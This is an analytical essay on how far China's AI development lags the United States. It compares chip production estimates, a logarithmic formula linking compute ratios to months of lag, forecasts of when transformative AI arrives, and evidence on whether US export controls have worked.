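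Chipmaking tools matter more as memory becomes easier to get. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest transistors, and the controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to use older machines and print each pattern in several steps, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to have about twice as many transistors per unit area as SMIC's through 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

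Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's by bandwidth, instead of about 1 per cent by arithmetic. China's position should therefore be slightly better in a forecast of how widely it can use AI than in a forecast of training.

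The estimates all put Huawei far behind, but they differ considerably on how much it makes. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. A B300 does about 2.3 times as much eight-bit arithmetic as an H100, so this is roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. Epoch AI's figure is probably higher because it includes stockpiled foreign memory and slower Chinese memory. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's share of China's domestic production of AI compute at about 80 per cent, which implies a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese chipmakers.

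### The 11-times estimate

Anthropic attributes its other main figure, an American advantage of about 11 times, to "one study" that it doesn't name in the text, so it's hard to tell which chips the study counted. The figure assumes tighter restrictions, so it doesn't describe the present or Anthropic's second scenario.

IFP's ratio for a year without exports or smuggling is 21 to 49, two to four times the study's 11. The study's ratio is closer to estimates based on each country's total compute, such as RAND's 10 or the 9 that Parrack used in response to Amodei's September essay. If the study also counted total compute, its figure is plausible. But in that case, tighter controls might do more to preserve the present ratio than to increase it, unless Chinese companies now get a great deal of compute that RAND and Parrack did not count, for example by renting it.

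### From a ratio to months

Suppose the compute used to train the best American models grows by a factor of c each year, and better methods make each unit of compute a times as productive each year. Effective compute then grows by c × a. Suppose also that the United States has R times as much compute as China and gets k times as much out of each unit. If China's effective compute grows at the same rate, it will reach today's American level once it has grown by a factor of R × k. The number of years this takes is L, where (c × a) to the power L equals R × k. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

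L = ln(R × k) / ln(c × a)

For example, if R = 11, c = 4.5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. If American and Chinese methods are equally good, k = 1 and the lag is ln 11 divided by ln 13.5, or 0.92 years (11 months). If American methods are three times as efficient, k = 3 and the lag is 16 months. Since methods improve threefold a year in this example, k = 3 means Chinese developers are using year-old methods. If k = 1 and methods never improve, a = 1 and the lag is 19 months.

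Those rates are only illustrative, but published ones give similar results. McGuire reports that the compute for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls to a quarter each year, which implies a = 4 for methods. With these two rates, the three lags become 10, 15 and 20 months. Compute could grow more slowly. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the world's total AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. If training runs grew at that rate and k were 1, the lag would be 13 months instead of 10.

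Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at sixteen-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 1.6-fold a year. Most of a 4.2-fold increase in compute must therefore come from using more chips or running them for longer, which depends on money and factories as well as chip design.

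The following table shows the lags that the formula gives for the ratios above, with k = 1, c = 4.2 and a = 4. They show how much the choice of ratio affects the result and are not forecasts by the organisations named.

| Source of the ratio | What it compares | R | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | Share of the world's advanced chips, 2024 | 5 | 7 |
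| RAND | Compute capacity, 2025 | 10 | 10 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute if the US tightens its restrictions | 11 | 10 |
| McGuire (high case) and Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25 | 14 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 21–49 | 13–17 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, unrestricted H200 exports | 1.2–6.7 | 1–8 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the ratio at these rates adds about three months to the lag, whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 20 to 40. If King is right that renting adds about 60 per cent to China's compute, ending all renting would lengthen the lag by only about two months.

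The formula can also be used to check Anthropic's better scenario. A lead of 12 months requires R × k to be about 17, and a lead of 24 months requires about 280. With R at 11, the 12-month lead would require American methods to be 1.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, which would put Chinese methods about four months behind. The 24-month lead would require them to be about 26 times as efficient, which would put Chinese methods more than two years behind. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore depends much less on the number of chips than on Anthropic's argument that an advantage in compute compounds into one in methods.

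Faster progress shortens the lag for a given ratio, because the follower needs less time to grow by the same factor. Anthropic expects AI to speed up its own development. Under this formula, that alone would shorten the American lead, measured in months. The lead could grow only if R or k rose fast enough to offset this.

### What overtaking would require

The lag is zero when R × k equals 1 and negative, meaning that China leads, only when R × k is below 1. All the ratios in the table are above 1, so China could overtake only if its methods were better by a factor larger than the ratio.

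One published estimate puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute below 1. IFP considered what would happen if the United States allowed exports of the B30A, a China-specific version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip that Trump declined to approve. In its most aggressive scenario, China would get 1.1 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as the United States. If both countries had equally good methods, the formula would put China ahead by less than two weeks, and an American edge in methods of about 10 per cent would cancel that lead. The estimate covers only one year's new chips. China would still have a smaller total stock, so to overtake the United States it would need more than one such year, or would have to put more of its new chips into a single project.

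In IFP's scenarios, exports can reduce the ratio both by adding to China's computing power and by limiting America's. H200s use much of the same memory and packaging capacity as Blackwell chips, so if supply is short, each chip made for China leaves less for American buyers. The results depend on how much China would spend. IFP assumes up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies in each H200 scenario, and calculates that, for training with eight-bit numbers, an H200 cluster would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster.

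Without a sudden change of this kind, China's effective compute would have to grow faster than that of the United States for years. If the United States started with 11 times as much compute and both countries had equal methods, China could reach parity in two years only if its annual growth factor were 3.3 times the American one. McGuire projects that Huawei's output will grow more slowly than Nvidia's through 2027. Epoch AI expects the output that Huawei can support with Chinese-made memory to rise only from about 1/200 of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1/100 in 2028. Under either projection, Huawei's own production would leave China far from parity.

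The formula also leaves out distillation, which can keep a developer closer to the frontier than its own compute would allow. If the present lag were six months, for example, R × k would be only about 4, well below RAND's ratio of ten. Distillation could explain the difference, as could smuggled and rented chips, or the national ratio may be a poor measure of the compute behind each country's best model.

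### National totals and the largest project

No country trains a model with all its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute is around 20 million H100-equivalents and that the frontier developers use less than half of it. If a forecast is about which country has the best model, R should compare the largest American project with the largest Chinese one.

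The AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its 15 per cent share into one national project, while the leading American company grows to between 15 and 20 per cent. The United States would still have five times as much compute as China, but its leading project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. At the rates used above, that would put the Chinese project two to three months behind.

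On the same figures, China could overtake the United States with far fewer chips. If it put its whole 15 per cent into one project while no American company had more than 10 per cent, the ratio between projects would be 0.67. If both used equally good methods, China would lead by nearly two months. The AI Futures Project accepts this possibility but thinks American companies are more likely to concentrate their compute than to spread it out. China would also have to stop using those chips for everything else, including serving customers.

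CSIS likewise argues that the compute a country can concentrate matters more than its national total. It judges that China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size used in the largest American training runs at the time, and might keep up as training runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips. But it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and its own production. China's smaller total would therefore matter much more by then.

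Exports could raise that limit quickly. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest data centre of the American company xAI, had in March 2026. IAPS thought the January rule would allow more than three times that many. McGuire considers exports of three million H200s in one year. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest in operation in late 2025.

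National totals are still the better measure for some purposes, such as estimating how much AI labour a country has. RAND compares AI systems to remote workers and argues that a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many. So a Chinese project could build a model as good as the best American one while China as a whole still had much less AI labour than the United States.

### Extending a trend

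A forecaster can also leave chips out of the calculation and extend a line through past results. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has tracked the percentage gap between the best American and Chinese models' scores on a public ranking. The American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, or by nearly 0.6 points a month. A straight line through those two readings reaches zero in about May 2025 and puts China 5.9 per cent ahead by March 2026. The actual American lead in March 2026 was 2.7 per cent, larger than in February 2025.

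A curve can also fit the same two points. If the gap shrank by a constant proportion each month instead of a constant number of points, it would have been about 0.3 per cent in March 2026, and China would have kept getting closer without ever taking the lead. Whether the forecast includes overtaking therefore depends on the choice between a line and this curve, and two points give no reason to prefer either. Adding the figure for March 2026 and fitting a new straight line moves the crossing by 15 months, from May 2025 to August 2026.

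Extending a straight line also assumes that moving ahead is no harder than catching up, though only a follower can copy. Scores jump when companies release models, so the slope depends partly on which releases fall just before each measurement.

Chip projections are also extrapolations, but from company plans instead of past scores, and those plans can be delayed or moved up. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028. *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), Компьютерное Обозрение's Ukrainian account of a September 2026 Reuters story, reports that Huawei is speeding up the release of new generations while it struggles to meet demand at home. Releasing a design earlier won't produce many more chips if memory is still scarce, but it could narrow the gap between individual chips that McGuire and Epoch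 AI projected for 2027.

### Scenarios and expert judgement

A scenario describes a sequence of events with an estimated lag at each stage, so it can include decisions that no formula covers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even though it concentrates its compute and steals American methods and model weights. The formula gives two to three months for the same distribution of chips, so the longer lag implies that American methods are up to 2.7 times as efficient, or that progress is slower than the rates used here.

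The AI Futures Project's forecast in *Why America Wins* depends on the speed of AI progress almost as much as on chips. The project expects China to produce advanced chips in significant quantities in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. It projects that the American lead will shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with weak enforcement, but will remain strong to 2035 and beyond with strict enforcement. It also says China would be in a strong position if AI progress were slower and the decisive period came in the 2030s.

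But a detailed scenario can obscure how much its forecast depends on a single judgement. The AI Futures Project argues that even if China had two to four times as much research talent as the United States, which it doubts, this would barely affect the race. It bases this on a model in which a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers run short of compute for experiments. If the effect of talent follows a simple power law between those two points, though, twice the talent would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent about 1.9 times as fast, which would make a considerable difference over several years. The conclusion that talent hardly matters depends on how the model treats small increases, which a reader of the scenario can't see.

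Forecasts that look like arithmetic also depend on expert judgement. To estimate the effect of H200 sales, McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export three million of the chips to China in 2026, and called Beijing's refusal to allow some earlier American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". IFP also expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s, and noted that Beijing had not restricted them. Washington then approved fewer than a million in the first six months, and Beijing held up even those. Both analyses were careful about performance and price, but their results depended more on the Chinese government's decisions, which neither could calculate.

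Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. CSIS expects China to hide both its weaknesses and its strengths, for example by putting large clusters of chips at industrial sites where their electricity use would not stand out. It suggests that the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. That delay would be as long as the lead Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028.

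## Why 2028?

Anthropic's argument for acting in 2026 depends on four assumptions about timing: transformative AI arrives by 2028, AI speeds up AI research enough to make an early lead grow, China still can't make enough advanced chips by then, and American rules written in 2026 take effect within about two years. Forecasters disagree most about when transformative AI will arrive and whether an early lead would grow. Anthropic hardly discusses how quickly rules take effect.

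### Forecasts of transformative AI

Anthropic gives two reasons for expecting transformative AI by 2028. One is scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. The other is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Neither reason by itself is enough to set a date. A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform given its inputs, but not how well a model must perform to do most expert work.

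Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a trend in the length of software tasks that its models can complete, which can be extended to 2028. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that this length now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. At the faster rate, models in March 2028 would complete tasks of about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks. At the slower rate, they would complete tasks of about 130 hours, or three weeks. Task length doesn't measure how well a model chooses which goals to pursue, and Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at this.

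In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the intern goal and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours.

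OpenAI published newer figures in November, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. If those rises continued in a straight line, the shares would reach 100 per cent in about February 2028 for the shorter tasks and July 2028 for the longer ones, close to OpenAI's target. But researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. Success rates also vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.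 High-level planning made up very little of what agents produced in August.

An automated AI researcher would not necessarily be transformative AI, which must also do most other intellectual work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects transformative AI to follow soon after automated AI researchers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reasons from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions, in 88 hours in 2026. AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers it can check. Patel thinks this skill is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works and cares little about theory.

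Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a much later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come after that year as before it. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

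| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Transformative AI | By 2028 |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
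| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips stays fixed. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that this feedback loop takes off within three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Someone who doubts the loop therefore has reason to doubt both the assumed arrival date and the assumption that a lead compounds.

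### Does an early lead compound?

Anthropic's argument that a compute advantage compounds gets stronger the more AI speeds up AI research. The best outside evidence of this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

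*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, METR had seen that evidence when it reached its conclusion. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

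Faster American research makes the lead grow only if Chinese research speeds up less. For example, suppose the lead is six months at the end of 2026, and American developers then work at twice their old pace for two years. An "old month" is the progress either country made in a month before AI began to help. By the end of 2028, the Americans have gained 48 old months. If Chinese developers work at s times the old pace, they gain 24s, so the gap becomes 54 − 24s old months. They then need (54 − 24s) / s calendar months to reach the level the Americans had at the end of 2028.

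| Chinese pace (s) | Gap at the end of 2028, in old months | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |

Under these assumptions, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would require Chinese developers to work at 1.1 to 1.5 times the old pace while American developers work at twice the old pace. If Chinese developers instead got the same help from AI six months after the Americans did, China would still reach each level of ability six months after the United States. The gap in ability would double, though, from six months of progress at the old pace to 12.

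Chinese developers could well get less research help from AI, because it needs chips to run. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI says compute is one of the limits on its research and expects it to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks. Anthropic adds that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so a chip shortage would make copying harder too.

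Unreleased models add to the leader's advantage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, in April 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The steady acceleration becomes clear when METR adds internal models. Chinese companies can't distil models they can't access, so these models may for some time give American developers help that nobody else can copy.

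How long the loop can run is much less certain. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's forecast depends on two years of it. Anthropic's June report describes a future in which the trend stalls, either because research judgement doesn't improve with more compute and data or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. If progress did stall, the leader would slow first and the follower could catch up.

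### Chinese chips and the delay before a rule works

The assumption about Chinese chips is the best supported for 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year with Chinese memory, so the assumption would hold even if the estimate were far too low. However, Anthropic itself expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research and development, which would also help Chinese engineers with models only a few months behind the frontier. They would still need factories and memory to produce better designs, so the effect should be larger in the 2030s than by 2028.

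Anthropic ends its paper by saying that policymakers' decisions "this year will determine the future of transformative AI". It doesn't explain why rules made in 2026 should show their results in 2028, but one reason could be the growth in compute. The AI Futures Project projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. If that rate held for another year, the chips that exist at the end of 2026 would provide only a fifth of the compute available at the end of 2028. Factories have yet to make the chips that would provide the rest, so governments can still influence who gets them.

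Events in 2026 also suggest a long delay. The first H200s reached China about seven months after the United States loosened its rule. Under the November rule, existing suppliers must have licences from February 2027. A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips then may already have a model in training or ready for release, so the effect on its best models might not appear until late 2027. Restrictions on chipmaking machines work more slowly, because Chinese factories keep the machines they already have. Measures against distillation could work much faster, since an American company can close a fraudulent account as soon as it finds one.

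### If transformative AI comes in 2027 or 2040

A date in 2027 would leave little time for new chip rules to take effect. At the same 2.25-fold growth, about two-thirds of the compute available in mid-2027 already exists, and a new restriction on chipmaking tools would change almost nothing by then. The restrictions of 2022 to 2025 would already have had most of their effect. Preventing distillation and theft of model weights would help more than rules on future chip production, and any American lead would probably be close to the present one.

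A very short timeline could also make relations with Beijing more important than extending the US lead by a few months. Kokotajlo expects AI companies will probably lose control of their systems within a few years unless they slow down substantially. Patel takes from the discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome will require a global treaty. A short timeline therefore strengthens the case for chip controls only for those who think a lead will make AI safer or give the United States useful bargaining power.

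An arrival date of 2028 is close to the most favourable one for new controls. It gives them two years to change who gets chips and leaves China too little time to replace the ones it loses. This doesn't mean Anthropic chose the year for that reason, but much of the policy argument depends on the date.

If transformative AI arrived in 2040, chip controls could not be expected to keep China short of chips at that point. The AI Futures Project expects China to be making advanced chips in quantity before then, even if the controls are strictly enforced. The controls might still slow China for years, but the United States would bear their drawbacks for 14 years, including the risk that they push China to build its own supply chain sooner.

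Even if Erdil's median is right, an earlier date is likely enough to matter for policy. A policy that helps only if a fast loop begins within three years would have a 10 to 20 percent chance of helping on Erdil's odds, and more than a 50 percent chance on Kokotajlo's. A government that accepted Erdil's odds could reasonably treat controls as insurance, and would then have to decide how much to give up for it.

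### Ding's critique

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic has the wrong timescale. In his newsletter, ChinAI, he treats the move from 2026–2027 to 2028 as part of a longer pattern. He writes that people have been telling him human-level AI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. In June 2026, Gordon Goldstein drew a similar estimate from Anthropic's report on self-improvement, describing the next breakthrough as "perhaps two years away" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

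The date has moved less than Ding's comparison suggests. Anthropic writes that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" in 2028, which allows for arrival in 2027, and Amodei's original forecast runs to the end of 2027. But Ding's broader point holds. Anthropic says the time to act is limited, and if the deadline keeps moving, the same argument for urgency can be made again every year with a later date.

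Ding's main objection is about how quickly a powerful model could be put to use once it exists. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies, those with uses across a whole economy, have taken decades to spread. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines more than ten of them. Electricity changed armed forces over several decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also says Anthropic's source for the claim about weeks is a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

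Ding's recent example is a small OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. The three engineers had to redesign their jobs around giving agents the right instructions and checking their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. An army or a large company would have to make similar changes across thousands of teams. If this takes a decade or more, the models available in 2028 will not determine the balance of power that year, and the long-term drawbacks of controls matter more.

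Ding also rejects the idea that China would use AI better than the United States if its models were equally good. Anthropic's second scenario depends on that idea. He says China has a "diffusion deficit". Although it has large cloud-computing companies such as Alibaba Cloud, its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. He adds that the American military probably leads the world in using private companies' cloud technology, and that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry. Cloud adoption is only indirect evidence about AI adoption, because AI takes less specialised skill to use. But Anthropic's evidence is mainly Beijing's plans for adoption, which are a weaker guide than a record of past adoption.

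Finally, Ding calls the choice between Anthropic's two scenarios a false one. He argues that China could keep pace in AI without spreading authoritarian rule, just as the internet did not make China, Russia or Iran democratic. Countries and companies can also mix American and Chinese technologies. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Ding says other scenarios are more likely than Anthropic's two but doesn't develop any. His argument implies one, in which transformative AI arrives in 2028, Chinese models are close behind, and neither country gains much for years.

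### Could self-improving AI break the historical pattern?

Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if it improves itself and so spreads faster. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that Ding gives this possibility only one sentence. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing view that, although electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity partly because people had to redesign them. AI that could do the redesigning would remove some of that delay.

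In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a position between these two. He argues that people should think of AI as a normal technology unless something breaks the pattern, such as self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. At the start of the year its median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median was more than $600 worth a day, and by October it was $2,400. One team has stopped holding the office hours where it helped colleagues fix their experiments. An organisation can evidently change how it works within months. But OpenAI builds the tools, employs experts in them and can measure much of its output, none of which is true of most companies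 or armies. In November its researchers were still complaining about agents' poor judgement and "AI slop".

Ding's historical evidence has little bearing on the lag between the best American and Chinese models. A few companies determine that lag, and they can use AI in their own research long before the rest of the economy adopts it. His evidence counts much more against Anthropic's claim that a lead in models, or a near-tie, would quickly change the balance of power.

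Current evidence for self-improvement is also much weaker than a break with history would require. Erdil describes the fast loop as about ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace, while METR measured a speedup of 1.9 times on well-defined tasks. If AI reached Erdil's pace and spread just as quickly, slow adoption would no longer hold China back, but a six-month lag would leave its models behind by the equivalent of ten years of progress at the old rate.

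## What would China have built without the controls?

At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell it chips freely. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), speakers at the hearing played down fears that China was about to take the lead but warned that more American chips would greatly help it. The United States did not follow the policy Mast described, so forecasters have to infer its outcome from indirect evidence.

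China's present lag doesn't show how much difference the controls made. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman (2026) interviews McGuire, who puts China about six to eight months behind. That lag reflects the controls, but also the smuggling and renting of chips that got around them, the distillation of American models and the much larger sums that American companies could spend. Nvidia was also improving its chips throughout. The lag is consistent with the view that the controls matter a great deal because China would otherwise have caught up, and with the view that they matter little because Chinese companies could not have paid for many more chips anyway.

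The controls also took years to cut the supply of American chips. Chinese companies bought 790,000 A800s and H800s, Nvidia's first chips for the Chinese market, before the October 2023 revision stopped the sales. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. CSIS projected that Chinese companies would also get 1.9 million of the weaker H20s and B20s in 2024 and 2025.

### Testimony from Chinese developers

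Chinese AI executives mostly say that a lack of compute holds them back. According to minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed every visible difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* notes that neither Liang nor the company has confirmed that the minutes are genuine. In another version of the discussion, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he calls the shortage of AI talent temporary and says training will solve it within two or three years.

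A founder raising money has a reason to describe a problem that money can solve. DeepSeek took its first outside funding only in May 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion. Liang also attributed the shortage of compute to both the restrictions on buying chips and China's lower investment in AI. His testimony is good evidence that compute is scarce, but it doesn't show how much of the scarcity comes from American rules and how much from smaller budgets.

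Other developers had spoken publicly in January at a Beijing summit organised by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds at less than 20 per cent that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* reports that he considered even that figure "highly optimistic". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) reports similar views at Tencent.

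English-language reports differ about what Lin was giving odds on. Business Today, following Bloomberg, describes a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs, while OODA Loop describes one surpassing companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The outcome in the Bloomberg version is harder to achieve, because a Chinese company could surpass those companies without a fundamental breakthrough.

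On either reading, Lin was forecasting a world with controls in force and H200 sales already announced, and he gave no odds for a world without controls. His explanation is more useful than his number. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at the summit put American computing infrastructure at 10 to 100 times the size of China's, and said this forces Chinese companies to use what they have on current projects, leaving little for experiments that might produce something new. The claim deserves some weight because companies rarely say publicly that they are behind, and these rivals gave the same account.

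American officials say the controls have worked. In April 2026, after a classified briefing by the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Rick Crawford, said the controls had "strengthened America's advantage". *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) gives no figures, and both men want tighter controls. The briefing may have contained better evidence than anything public, but outsiders can't check it.

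### What happened when the rules changed

Sudden policy changes can work as natural experiments, because Chinese models might get worse soon after Washington blocks a chip or better soon after it allows one. Washington has done both since 2025, and neither change has visibly affected Chinese models.

The Commerce Department blocked the H20 in April 2025, which left Nvidia with unsold stock and a multibillion-dollar charge. The US government reversed the decision that summer, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025.

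The episode provides little evidence about Chinese models. Companies already had large stocks of H20s. The chip is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them. A shortage would therefore have shown up first in higher prices or stricter limits for users. The American lead in Stanford's AI Index grew by one percentage point between February 2025 and March 2026, but one company's release can change the lead by that much.

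The H200 is a better test because it is good at training. Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show 150,000 approved chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Beijing let companies bring in small batches but made them keep the rest of their purchases outside the mainland, for instance in Hong Kong, so that domestic chipmakers would have customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) adds that officials wanted companies to use the American chips for training and Chinese ones for inference.

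| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers applied to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved in the same period | 879,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Reached the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong doesn't fit well with Nvidia's sales. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was roughly $37,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October would be about 65,000 chips. Nvidia's own price was probably lower, but it would have to be $4,000 a chip for the sales to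 cover all 600,000. Either Nvidia recorded most of its sales of those chips in another period or under another destination, or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

The H200 licences can't explain Kimi K3, China's best model of 2026, because Moonshot launched it in July and the first sizeable deliveries of H200s came around August. Developers may use those chips for models released in 2027, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping more.

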